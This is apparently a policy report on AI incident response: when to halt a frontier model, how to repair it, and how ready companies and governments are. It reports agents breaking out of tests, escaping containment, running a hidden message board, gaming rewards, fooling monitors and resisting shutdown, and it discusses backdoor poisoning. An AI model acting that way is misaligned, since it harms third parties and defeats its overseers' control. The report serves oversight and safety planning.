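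A cheap first step avoids much of this problem. Suppose staff can freeze only the affected run and cut its network access for two hours while they investigate, at a cost of $50,000. Doing this 200 times costs $10 million. If the investigations clear 190 alerts and each of the other ten leads to a one-day halt, the total is $30 million, or $150,000 per alert. The response now pays for itself if an alert has more than a 0.03% chance of being real. This assumes that the freeze contains the agent and that staff don't wrongly clear a real alert. If they wrongly cleared one real alert in ten, the threshold would rise only to about 0.033%.

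Triggers agreed in advance let staff act on an observation instead of an estimate. Staff can't estimate small probabilities under pressure, but they can see whether an agent in a closed test has reached the internet. If a written rule always requires a freeze when that happens, the person on call doesn't have to justify the cost. O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic triggers where a failure could move quickly, and manual ones for cases the rules didn't foresee.

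#### The decision of 27 June

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide whether to stop a single evaluation, which would have cost far less than stopping a whole model. OpenAI hasn't published the cost, but if it was $100,000, stopping was worthwhile if it had more than a 0.02% chance of averting $500 million of harm, or more than a 1% chance of averting $10 million.

The staff had already linked the alert to agents that were using the software store as a message board and as a "network pivot", a stepping stone to other machines. They knew that nobody had set this up for the agents, but they had to guess whether it would lead to harm. On these figures, continuing was reasonable only if they were more than 99% sure that no harm would follow, and it is hard to see how they could have been.

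This overstates the case for stopping, though. The agents broke into Hugging Face during evaluations that OpenAI started or resumed after rebuilding the store in July. If staff had stopped the June run and simply restarted it the next day, the break-in might have happened anyway. Most of the benefit of stopping would have come from what staff found during the pause. Suppose there was a one in ten chance that they would have found enough to prevent the break-in. The threshold would then be ten times higher, at 0.2% for the larger harm and 10% for the smaller one. Stopping still looks right, but for the smaller harm the decision was closer than hindsight suggests.

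Stopping the run and checking the store on 27 June could also have ended the store's compromise a week earlier, a benefit that doesn't depend on Hugging Face. Agents had obtained administrator credentials for the store on 26 June and kept using that access until the outage on 4 July.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and the run was still on hold on 18 August, when the company described these measures. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figure.

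A pre-agreed trigger contributed to OpenAI's decision to slow work on its Astra model. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that the unreleased model had "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a model at this level during development, not just at release. OpenAI did not wait for proof that Astra had reached this level before slowing work on it and pausing internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It has since released Astra.

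Some Astra training and testing continued in environments that met the new standard, while a significant number of other workloads waited for engineers to move them. Safety and alignment work moved first. Pausing selectively was sensible, because stopping everything would also have stopped the research needed to make the model safer. OpenAI rarely halts work, but it also expanded the automated monitoring that helps it know when it should. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

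The second pause followed the escape on 20 September, in which a research model found a gap in the network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a person acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the automatic shutdown then failed, so the run continued for two and a half hours after the alert.

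The alert arrived and a person saw it, but the switch failed. Perhaps the person assumed that the software had stopped the run. An automatic stop needs regular tests on real workloads and a second alarm that sounds if the run is still going a minute later. Some models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down in experiments, so a switch must work even if the model interferes.

OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had checked its fixes. It abandoned the training run of the model that had escaped and planned to start a new one.

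### Commercial pressure

OpenAI chose to make these pauses. A company under more financial strain might not, partly because it would pay for the halt while others would suffer most of the harm. If the company in the invented example had to pay only $20 million of the $500 million in damage, its threshold for a $2 million halt would rise from 0.4% to 10%, and it would rationally ignore many alerts that society would want it to act on. Large fines or full liability for the damage would bring the two thresholds closer.

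Competition adds to the pressure, because customers who lose a model may switch to a rival and stay there. O'Brien and colleagues worried that careful companies would fall behind careless ones. The leading developers could all slow down together, and in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow development so that safeguards could catch up. TechSpot reports that this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, since agreements between rivals to hold back their products can violate competition law. A government order avoids that problem because companies can comply without making a deal with each other.

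### Services that depend on the model

The cost of a halt also depends on who is using the model. If stopping it for a day would do $100 million of damage at hospitals and power companies, the threshold in the example rises from 0.4% to about 20%, and a company would hesitate even over a fairly convincing alert. Besides protecting patients, good fallbacks lower the cost of a halt, which makes it possible to stop a dangerous model earlier.

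Past withdrawals are a poor guide to shutting down a model that people depend on, such as one that has been part of a hospital's routine for two years. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues observe that neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it. The same is true of Fable and Mythos 5, which had been out for only three days when the June order arrived.

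*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of frontier AI in critical infrastructure from Australia's science agency, explains why operators find this hard. Their systems have to run continuously, which leaves little time for testing, and they often can't see inside a vendor's model. In one scenario, a grid company uses a vendor's assistant to diagnose faults. An attacker tampers with a document the assistant reads, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and a tired operator accepts it. Other tools reuse the bad information, and the response slows down because nobody is sure whether the vendor or the grid company is responsible.

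Thapa and colleagues recommend limiting what such a system may do from the start by giving it narrow permissions, requiring people to approve important actions, and having engineers keep a way to restore an earlier state. If the assistant can only make recommendations, the grid company can disconnect it without touching the controls that keep the power on.

A fallback also needs enough capacity. If a hospital's model checks 600 scans a night for urgent problems, and the two radiologists on duty can each read ten scans an hour, they would need 30 hours to get through one night's scans without it. The hospital could arrange for more radiologists to be on call, have staff sort scans by symptoms, or keep an older model ready. A second product is useful only if it runs on a different underlying model, so the hospital has to ask about this before signing the contract. The hospital also has to practise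 using its fallback, because staff who have relied on a model for years may no longer be quick without it.

Developers can help by keeping a list of safety-critical customers and giving them a few hours' warning when the danger allows it. They could also keep the model running for those customers alone. In another hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company rejects this option because attackers could break into the approved accounts and continue from there. The company cuts off everyone and gives safety-critical customers priority for help switching to simpler systems or human operators.

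### Copies beyond reach

None of this authority helps with a copy that nobody can find. Fortune (2026) observed that in July OpenAI could still identify the responsible model and control access to it, and that a model its developer could no longer locate or shut off would be a harder problem. An order to the developer also accomplishes little once weights have been stolen or openly released.

Even copies on a developer's own servers can be hard to find. A shutdown order on 19 July would have missed the last version of OpenAI's research model, which staff found only ten days later. Developers could keep a register of every place where each model and its derivatives run. They could test the register with drills in which staff pick a model at random and time how long it takes to stop every copy.

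## When may a model return to use, and must it be retrained?

After a dangerous model has been stopped, somebody has to decide whether it may run again and what must change first. Retraining from scratch was practical for the invented bank's small fraud model, but a frontier model can take months and tens of millions of dollars or more to train, and its developer may not know what caused the fault. Retraining makes sense if the fault is in the weights, but it will probably fail unless the developer also removes whatever in the training process caused the model to misbehave.

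### Repair options

Developers train a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the text in a huge collection of documents. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of good examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (software or another model) scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A fault can enter at any stage, and some repairs involve redoing more of these stages than others.

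| Repair | What changes in the model | Cost | What could survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters, monitors and new instructions | Nothing, only the software around it | Days to weeks of engineering, then extra computing on every request | The tendency itself, wherever the model runs without them |
| Rollback to an older version | All the weights, which return to an earlier release | Hours of work, and the loss of newer abilities | Faults the older version already had |
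| Further training on corrected behaviour | Many weights, each by a little | Days to weeks | Backdoors, and the fault in situations unlike the new examples |
| Unlearning | Weights that help the model use particular knowledge | Days to weeks, and some loss of related knowledge | Knowledge that a little more training brings back |
| Retraining from an earlier checkpoint | Everything the model learned after the checkpoint | The discarded training, from days to months | Earlier faults, and any cause still present in the training tasks |
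| Retraining from scratch | All the weights | Months, and the full cost of training | Any cause still present in the data or tasks |
| Permanent withdrawal | Nothing, but the model stops running | Lost sales and research | Copies held elsewhere, and successors trained the same way |

Changing the software and instructions a model runs with can make it misbehave much less often, even without retraining. After the July break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the computers around it while taking ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and standing instructions. But if a model had attacked in one run out of 20, a 100-fold drop would still leave attacks in one run out of 2,000, or about 50 in 100,000. The weights also stay the same, so a thief who copied them would get a model with its original tendency to attack.

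Monitors can fail in ways that only a test reveals. The monitor that Claude Mythos 5 would have fooled with its talk of a simulation flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could see the model's written reasoning, but about 50% when Anthropic's researchers hid that reasoning. Reading the reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. Jack Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

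Rollback is quick, but an older model isn't always safer. Anthropic put its models through a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 27%. But in a separate set of ordinary programming tasks, Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape its test environment more often, in 70% of runs compared with 59% for Mythos 5. Before rolling back, staff need to test the older version for the fault they are trying to fix and for other faults.

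Unlearning is better suited to preventing misuse than to correcting agents that exceed their limits. Engineers choose some hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a virus more infectious, and train the model to do badly on it while keeping its other abilities. Recklessness is a tendency, so there is no obvious set of knowledge to remove. Unlearning may also only hide what the model knows. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich and Princeton fine-tuned a model on ten unrelated examples and recovered most of the hazardous abilities that a leading unlearning method had removed. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes an alternative that starts in pretraining, in which developers confine dual-use knowledge to particular modules that they can later switch on or off. Developers can't use this method on a model already trained in the usual way.

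Anthropic has used an earlier checkpoint to repair a frontier model. In February 2026, staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in reinforcement learning, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that didn't mention one. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from a checkpoint that predated the habits. Little training was lost because staff noticed the habits within days. If they had found them after release, they might have had to discard months of work.

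### Does retraining cure the fault?

Retraining from scratch gives a model new weights, but reusing the same data can bring back the same fault. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights), trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size, although earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data. The same pattern held for fine-tuning.

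If the documents in the largest dataset averaged 1,000 tokens, there were about 260 million of them, and a random check of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including at least one poisoned document. Adding clean text doesn't reduce the poison's effect. These models were much smaller than today's frontier models, but the trend gives developers little reason to hope that size alone will help. A developer who retrains without finding the poisoned documents may well get the backdoor again.

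The training rewards can be at fault instead of the data. OpenAI's investigators found a rising rate of complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files or grading code, in one training run for the main research model involved in the July break-in. The training then reinforced this cheating. They also found that an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package had exploited a flaw in its testing interface, copied the original program and received a high score.

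OpenAI says only that this reinforcement may have contributed to the model's behaviour in July. If it did, repeating the same training from an earlier checkpoint would reward the same cheating, and the fault could return. OpenAI is therefore expanding its use of graders that judge how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders give credit for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

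To test whether learning to cheat can lead a model to attack, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 of its own training environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) that it knew were open to cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this version attacked in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but it doesn't prove that removing the flawed environments afterwards would correct a model that had already learned the behaviour.

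Removing the flawed environments is also slow. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them for problems, and required each one to pass a new review before reuse. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so some flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

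#### Training on cases like the test

One way to repair a model is to collect examples of the situation in which it misbehaved and train it to behave well in that situation. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this on Claude Sonnet 4 in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested the model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime, and it did so in 22% of cases. They then trained copies of the model on different material.

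| Training material | Amount | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Chats in which the AI advises a person facing a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

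Training on thousands of examples of good behaviour had surprisingly little effect until the examples included reasons. More importantly, training on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve scores in separate audits of other kinds of misbehaviour, where the model trained on advice did best. Kutasov and colleagues point out that training directly on such dilemmas is risky because it removes the visible symptom and leaves most of the misalignment in place. A developer that trained its model on a replica of the Hugging Face incident and then tested it on the same replica could get an excellent score but learn very little about whether the model was still misaligned.

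The cause they identified was also quite different from OpenAI's, because they concluded that nothing had rewarded the blackmail. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, so it hadn't taught the model how to behave when it had tools and could act on its own. The remedy was to add broader training, whereas OpenAI has to stop its graders from rewarding cheating. Choosing sensibly between these remedies requires knowing the cause.

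An Anthropic experiment from 2025 found a similar gap between behaviour in chats and on agent tasks. According to its summary, quoted by thezvi in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, a model that had learned to cheat also attempted sabotage, and ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests but not on agent tasks. Preventing the cheating worked, as did making the safety training more varied and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which stopped the cheating from spreading into other bad behaviour. In December 2026, Lindsey still judged that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

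Better training seems to reduce harmful behavior but not eliminate it. In the hacking exercise where Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of runs, two newer models did so less often: Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape in the programming tasks. Anthropic credits the improvement to changes in its training environments, but it could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning behind Mythos 5's break-in. That makes it hard to predict whether the improvement will last into the next model.

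### Showing that a repair worked

Counting incidents in ordinary runs is an impractical way to test a repair. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, one of which included four runs. In total, six runs had break-ins, or about one in 23,500. To show with 95% confidence that a repaired model breaks in less often, testers would need about 70,000 runs without a break-in, and the six runs that had one lasted between 10 and 34 hours each.

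Testers can get an answer far sooner by recreating the conditions that set off the fault, such as a task with no permitted solution. If the fault appears in 82% of runs under those conditions, even 20 runs would reveal a large improvement. But the developer may have trained the model on similar cases, so somebody outside the training team should write some of the tests and keep them secret. The model may also recognise a simulation. In the hacking exercise, the newer Claude models did severe harm only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. It is unclear whether they would behave better or worse in a real network.

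Commercial judgement also affects the decision. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One included a few early environments that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle and giving up. Anthropic left these out of the other version because it had weak evidence that they made the model lazier. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between past training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable. The choice was defensible given what the company knew at the time. Anthropic has since found that more training of this kind reduces biased reasoning, and admits that its checks before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as in Mythos 5's break-in.

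### Conditions for a restart

Nobody can test a repaired model without running it, so containment must be ready first. This is a good reason for practice 7 of the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, which calls for strengthening containment before any restart. The guidance also recommends having people and AI systems attack the controls before a company relies on them, and running agents on single-use machines where possible. Deleting these machines after each run would leave agents without a lasting place for messages, like the one OpenAI's software store provided.

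After its own incidents, Anthropic set detailed conditions for outside organisations that run hacking tests on its unreleased models:

- Staff check before every evaluation that the environment has no internet access, unless the test needs it.
- The model first tries to break out under close supervision, and has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Staff confirm that each task has a solution.
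- The instructions set limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") and don't make claims about the environment that could turn out to be false.
- A live monitor ends any run that goes out of bounds and alerts a person.

The rule about solvable tasks deserves more attention than usual, because agents that could not succeed honestly kept looking for other ways. Before the break-in, ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack came from those 198.

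A company can also restart in stages. While its largest training run stayed on hold, OpenAI used smaller runs to gather evidence about model behaviour and the new safeguards. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This monitoring may become less effective over time. Lindsey notes that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than Sol's, so the company should measure how much its monitors catch in each new model rather than only confirm that they are on.

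### Deletion orders as a precedent

US authorities have already forced companies to destroy models. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had misled users about facial recognition. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the models it had built with users' photos. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy any algorithms it had derived from data collected from children without their parents' consent. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement because the company gives up what it gained from breaking the law.

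The precedent shows that a US agency can act against a trained model as well as against the data or the company's money. It is less useful as a guide to repairing models. Everalbum could prove that a new model was free of the disputed photos by showing what data it was trained on, but a record of training data can't prove that a model is no longer reckless. The orders also left each company free to train a replacement, because the complaints were about where the data came from rather than what the models did.

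An FTC case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is a closer precedent because the harm came partly from the system's mistakes. Rite Aid's facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In 2023, the company agreed to stop using such technology for five years and to delete the images it had collected, along with any algorithms built from them. The settlement also sets conditions for using such a system again. Rite Aid must have safeguards in place, and it must stop using the system if it can't control the risks.

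Even so, a frontier developer would have good arguments against a similar order. The FTC acts on unfair or deceptive practices that harm consumers, and an unreleased research model has no consumers. These companies settled, so judges have rarely had to decide how far the remedy extends. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the federal government also told the FTC to review past orders that unduly burden AI innovation. Any order should require the developer to quarantine the model first and let it delete the model only after investigators have finished.

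### What a retraining requirement could say

It would be better for a law to require retraining only if the incident was serious, for example because an agent broke into somebody else's computers, and investigators can still reproduce the behaviour after the developer has fixed the model's test environment and instructions. Reproducing it then would suggest that the weights are part of the problem. A model that behaves well once its test environment is properly closed and its instructions are clear might need only monitoring, so requiring retraining after every serious incident would often lead to the wrong repair.

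The developer should choose the method, since it knows how it trained the model, but it shouldn't be the only judge of the result. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request measures to reduce a risk when its evaluation of a model raises serious and substantiated concern. Those measures could include retraining, although the article doesn't mention it. No US agency has a comparable general power over frontier models.

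The standard of proof should be written down before retraining starts, or the developer will be tempted to settle for whatever score it gets. The developer could be required to name the suspected cause, show that it has removed it, and pass tests that its training team has never seen. If the limit were severe harm in no more than 1% of simulated runs, about 300 runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the model meets it. The developer would also have to show that the new model is no worse in other respects, including how well monitors can follow what it does.

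Outside evaluators would be the best people to hold the secret tests and check the claim about the cause. They would need the training records as well as the finished model. Anthropic has agreed to give METR eight weeks, with a possible extension, to investigate its four break-ins, and to give it access to employees who may share confidential information. Evaluators checking a repair would need similar access and might take about as long.

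GovAI recommends a more flexible duty. Developers would have to plan how to fix a failure, somebody would check that they had done it, and other companies would learn the lessons. The plan could include retraining, but retraining would not be automatic. The follow-up matters most because a company can choose the right fix and still not carry it out fully, as Anthropic's experience with dismissed warnings illustrates. A regulator could ask for a sample of the dismissed warnings and have somebody else review them.

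### The case against mandatory retraining

Ordering a developer to retrain a model from scratch would often be the most wasteful response, even though it would sound the safest. Retraining could take months and cost the full price of a frontier model, and a developer that doesn't know the cause of the fault might build it in again. Meanwhile, customers would keep using an older model that could have worse faults. The expense would also affect how companies describe their incidents. If a company had to give up a model whenever the weights were blamed, its investigators would be under pressure to blame something easier to change, such as a network setting.

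New training can also create faults. Mythos Preview used disclaimers to game the reward that was meant to make it more honest. Training a model against a monitor can teach it to evade the monitor, so Anthropic had to modify its new escape detector before using it during reinforcement learning. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. A company rushing to retrain a model before a legal deadline would be more likely to make such mistakes.

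When the fault lies outside the model, there is often a quicker fix than retraining. Anthropic believes that none of its four break-ins would have happened if the test environments had been closed to the internet as intended. Closing a connection takes minutes, and removing unsolvable tasks from a benchmark takes perhaps a few days. These fixes don't change the model's tendencies. That may be acceptable for a research model used only in a secure laboratory, but it is harder to accept in a model that thousands of customers will use as an agent, because some of them will give it impossible tasks and internet access.

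## How ready are companies and governments for a failure that spreads?

A developer can take its time over repairs only if the failure has stayed on its own servers. Once the failure spreads to other companies or countries, the outcome depends on plans that several organisations made separately, before they knew what would go wrong. Outsiders can judge most of those plans only by reading them, because companies and governments have rarely shown how well they work.

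### What companies have promised

Twelve AI companies have published the frontier safety frameworks they promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. A framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Firm commitments ("we will") earned more than tentative ones ("we may consider"). The median company scored 18%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

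Risk treatment, which covers safeguards and monitoring, is the part of the assessment closest to incident response. Stelling and colleagues also scored each company's commitment to stop work if its safeguards fall short.

| Company | Overall | Risk treatment | Commitment to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 50% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 25% or below |
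| Microsoft | 18% | 28% | 25% or below |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 50% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 21% | 25% or below |

Anthropic earned only half marks for its commitment to stop because the commitment was firmer for training than for models already in use. It promised to pause the training of more capable models and mentioned withdrawing a released model as a last resort. Otherwise it promised only to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", which lets the company decide what is acceptable. OpenAI promised to halt development at its highest danger level but did not address withdrawing a model from customers. xAI wrote that it "may" shut a system down temporarily. With such wording, staff still have to argue during an emergency about whether to stop.

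The frameworks also focus on dangers the companies have already listed, usually two to four kinds, such as biological weapons and hacking. Nearly every company scored zero on finding unlisted risks. An unapproved message board for agents was not an obvious danger to list, and a plan that starts only when a model crosses a known threshold might not have started in May 2026.

These scores measure what companies wrote, so a company with good private procedures but a thin document scores badly, and one that breaks its promises can score well. SaferAI, the non-profit that did the scoring, had helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. Anthropic's score is out of date because it applies to a May 2025 policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

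In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Google DeepMind had said it would "aim to" share information with authorities if a model posed a serious risk to public safety that the company had not reduced. Anthropic had promised to tell the US government when a model needed stronger protection than the company's standard level.

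OpenAI gave the institute the fullest answer of the five, describing formal response plans, escalation thresholds, on-call staff and the ability to roll back a model worldwide. In 2025 it had rolled back an update that made ChatGPT too flattering. The description may well have been accurate, but in the summer of 2026 the early warnings still did not reach the people leading the response.

Some of the gaps have since narrowed. Since January 2026, California's law has required large developers to publish how they respond to critical safety incidents. OpenAI now has a procedure for disclosing incidents and a 30-minute rule for severe alerts. The rule's first known test, in September, ended with a failed automatic shutdown.

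Published results of drills are much harder to find. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had held at least one full live emergency drill in the previous year. It also claimed to have a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and a tested ability to roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours. That is more than any of the five Western companies reported, but the institute's summary doesn't give the drill's scenario, its timings or the faults it found. A 12-hour rollback would be far too slow for an agent that is breaking into computers, though it would be fine for a chatbot that flatters its users.

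### National plans

#### United Kingdom

In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, concluded that the British government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. According to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the centre called the existing safeguards, which relied heavily on companies' voluntary promises, "imperfect and fragile". It wanted ministers to be able to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to a model. The emergencies the centre had in mind included a terrorist attack and the disruption of critical infrastructure, according to TIME, which saw the report before publication.

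The centre also recommended regular tests of the whole country's readiness, with the leading AI companies taking part. These tests could begin before any legislation passes, and ministers would learn from them which powers they would need in an emergency but don't have.

#### United States

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a short section on incident response. It asks NIST to work with industry to include AI in response teams' standards and equipment, and CISA to revise its playbooks so that agencies' security chiefs consult their AI officers during an incident. These are sensible additions to an existing system, but they don't settle who would be in charge. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, calls the plan an ambitious foundation and lists incident response among the capacities the government needs to build.

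Staffing is another weakness. IAPS's *Building AI Surge Capacity* finds that the federal teams with expertise in AI security are often small and overextended, and that most of the relevant experts work elsewhere. The government has ways to borrow them, but slow hiring, security clearances and conflict-of-interest rules make this difficult. If an agency starts the paperwork only when an emergency begins, the experts will probably arrive too late to help.

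The draft in CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) is the best available template for dividing up the work. It splits the response to a serious cyber incident into four jobs, each with a lead.

| Job | Lead | What it would mean if an agent broke into a company |
|---|---|---|
| Asset response | CISA | Helping the victim protect its systems |
| Threat response | Justice Department and FBI | Finding out who was responsible and holding them to account |
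| Intelligence support | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Passing on what the intelligence agencies know |
| Affected entity response | The victim, if it is a private company | Running its own recovery |

For incidents at level 3 or above on a national severity scale, the agencies can form a joint group to coordinate operations, while a White House group handles policy. A victim would not have to work out which agency does what.

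The draft has no lead for stopping the agent at its source. Threat response comes closest, but police and prosecutors focus on catching an attacker, and the developer of a runaway agent may be a cooperative company that has lost track of its own test. A fifth job, led by an agency that already knows the developers' emergency contacts, would fill the gap. The draft also covers only the cyber part of an incident. If the agent caused a blackout, other emergency plans would govern the response to the blackout, so the cyber and blackout teams would need to practise together.

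#### China

China added AI to its national disaster planning earlier than most countries, listing AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases in its February 2025 National Emergency Response Plan. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* calls China the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at the national level and urges Australia to do the same. A later incident supports this advice, since news of the June 2026 break-in at Australia's statistics portal arrived in a general government inbox.

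Chinese law divides the handling of every emergency into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for warning signs, response and rescue, and rebuilding. In September 2025, a national standards committee applied these phases to generative AI in guidelines with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The guidelines recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, and tell companies to assess their own response after an incident.

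Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, find a gap between the disasters considered in China's national plan and the harms addressed by its detailed rules, which deal mostly with unlawful content and ordinary security problems. A standard from April 2025, for example, covers 31 kinds of risk, including discrimination and unreliable service. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for catastrophic dangers, and to require every frontier developer to have a safety framework like those used in the West.

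Their proposal would strengthen the first two phases much more than the last two. They compare it to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. If Chinese developers then wrote frameworks as vague as most of the twelve that SaferAI scored, China would have better warning of a catastrophe but would know little more about how to respond.

### How 24 countries compare

The World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, published the broadest comparison so far, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, in November 2026. Researchers searched public records in 24 countries, including the United States, China, Britain and India, for evidence on 22 kinds of readiness. They placed each country in one of five tiers for each kind, and counted the top two as "relatively stable arrangements".

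| Capacity | Countries with stable arrangements | Approximate number out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for signs of risk | About two-thirds | 16 |
| Responding to incidents, recovering and learning from them | About 40% | 10 |
| Cross-border notification and joint exercises | Under 30% | 7 at most |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | About a quarter | 6 |
| Controlling deployment, including suspending a model | About a fifth | 5 |

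More countries can monitor for AI incidents than can respond to them, and fewer still have practised notifying neighbouring countries. The requirements for "stable" are also fairly low. For incident response, a country could meet them with an emergency plan that covers AI, an arrangement between agencies and one exercise since 2024, even if the exercise went badly.

However, the assessment gave no credit for secret arrangements, and its evidence stops at 31 August, before NIST, NSA and CISA issued guidance in October. The World Internet Conference charted each country's results on the 22 kinds of readiness but did not combine them into overall scores or a ranking.

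### When one country should alert others

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. An official works through them in order and reaches one of three results. "Escalate" means countries must coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

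The third criterion matters most for a fast-moving failure. It calls for immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm, if a model has helped with a weapon of mass destruction, if its weights have been copied out or if its developer has lost control of it. In these cases there is little time to act, the harm could be permanent, and the developer may see the start of the incident but not its effects. The idea comes from public health, where a country must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox.

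Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-backed hacking campaign that used Claude. They worked less well for harm that builds slowly, such as psychological damage to chatbot users, because no single conversation looks like an emergency.

#### An agent that copies itself

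Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test on a Saturday and installs itself on rented servers in Germany, a university's computers in Brazil and a cloud service in Singapore. Nobody has been hurt. In one version, the agent takes the model's weights with it, so each copy can run without the developer. In the other, it copies only its own software and notes, and each copy uses stolen access keys to reach the model through the developer's service.

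| Criterion | With the weights | Without the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help cause the incident? | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Is it in an excluded field, such as military use? | No | No |
| 3. Does it meet a condition for immediate escalation? | Yes, copied weights | Arguable |
| 4. Is it part of a pattern with one cause? | No need to ask | Yes, so officials assess the three break-ins together |
| 5. How severe is the harm? | No need to ask | Low: stolen computing time |
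| 6. Does containment need several countries? | No need to ask | Yes |
| 7. Is there irreversible harm with effects abroad? | No need to ask | Probably not |
| 8. Is it a near miss that exposes a wider weakness? | No need to ask | Probably |
| Result | Escalate | Alert, unless criterion 3 applies |

If the model's weights have left the company's control, Germany, Brazil and Singapore should hear about it immediately, even though California's law would not yet require a report because nobody has died or been injured.

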